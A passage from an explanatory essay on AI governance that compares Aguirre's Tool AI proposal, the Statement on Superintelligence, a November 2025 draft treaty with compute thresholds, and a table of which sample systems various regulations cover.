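Aguirre defines Tool AI as AI that people can control and that stays outside the triple intersection. His category is wider than Karnofsky's because it can include a narrow system that acts. The essay's chapter *Engineering the future* also allows composite systems, which combine several AI models with ordinary software into a whole that is general and highly capable, although no component comes close to AGI. People must make the important decisions, and any autonomous part needs a guaranteed limit on what it can do. The guarantee must state a probability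 of failure and give a reason to believe that figure.

This resembles Drexler's collection of services, and Ngo's worry about the overseer applies here too. Aguirre's answer to that worry depends on the guarantees. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but he calls extending this to complex systems, perhaps including AI itself, "a very ambitious program". In the meantime, his compute limits offer some protection. They apply to the combined computation of all the models that contribute to an output, so a developer could not avoid them by splitting one large system into many small ones.

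### Proposals for a ban

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This description covers breadth and skill but doesn't mention autonomy, so the ban would apply to an oracle that surpassed people at nearly everything but not to a superhuman hurricane model. A sufficiently capable version of Bengio's Scientist AI could also fall under the ban, although Bengio signed the statement.

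Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, published a more detailed draft treaty in November 2025. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but officials could make exceptions for fields such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A self-driving car is an agent, so these exceptions favour specialist systems whether or not they are agents. Officials would also need to look closely at each project, because "medical technology" could include a protein-design model that someone might misuse.

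| Rule or proposal | What it uses to draw the line | Sample systems it catches | Sample systems it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose rules | Generality, estimated from compute and language | Question-answering model; computer-using agent | Trading algorithm; probably the genome-design model; translation service with its own specialised model |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Use | Any of the five, in a listed use | All five, in other uses |
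| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Compute, with a lower threshold for biological data | Question-answering model and computer-using agent above 10²⁶; genome-design model above 10²³ | Trading algorithm; translation service; small genome-design models |
| California's SB 53 | Generality and compute | Question-answering model and computer-using agent above 10²⁶ | All three specialists |
| Aguirre's tiers | Number of strong properties, plus a compute limit | Computer-using agent and, if easily made to act, question-answering model, most strictly; trading algorithm and genome-design model, more lightly | Translation service below expert level |
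| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Breadth and skill | Question-answering model and computer-using agent, once far better than people at nearly everything | All three specialists |
| Draft treaty of November 2025 | Compute, with exceptions by field | Any of the five above 10²⁴, unless officials exempt it | Small specialists; systems in exempted fields |
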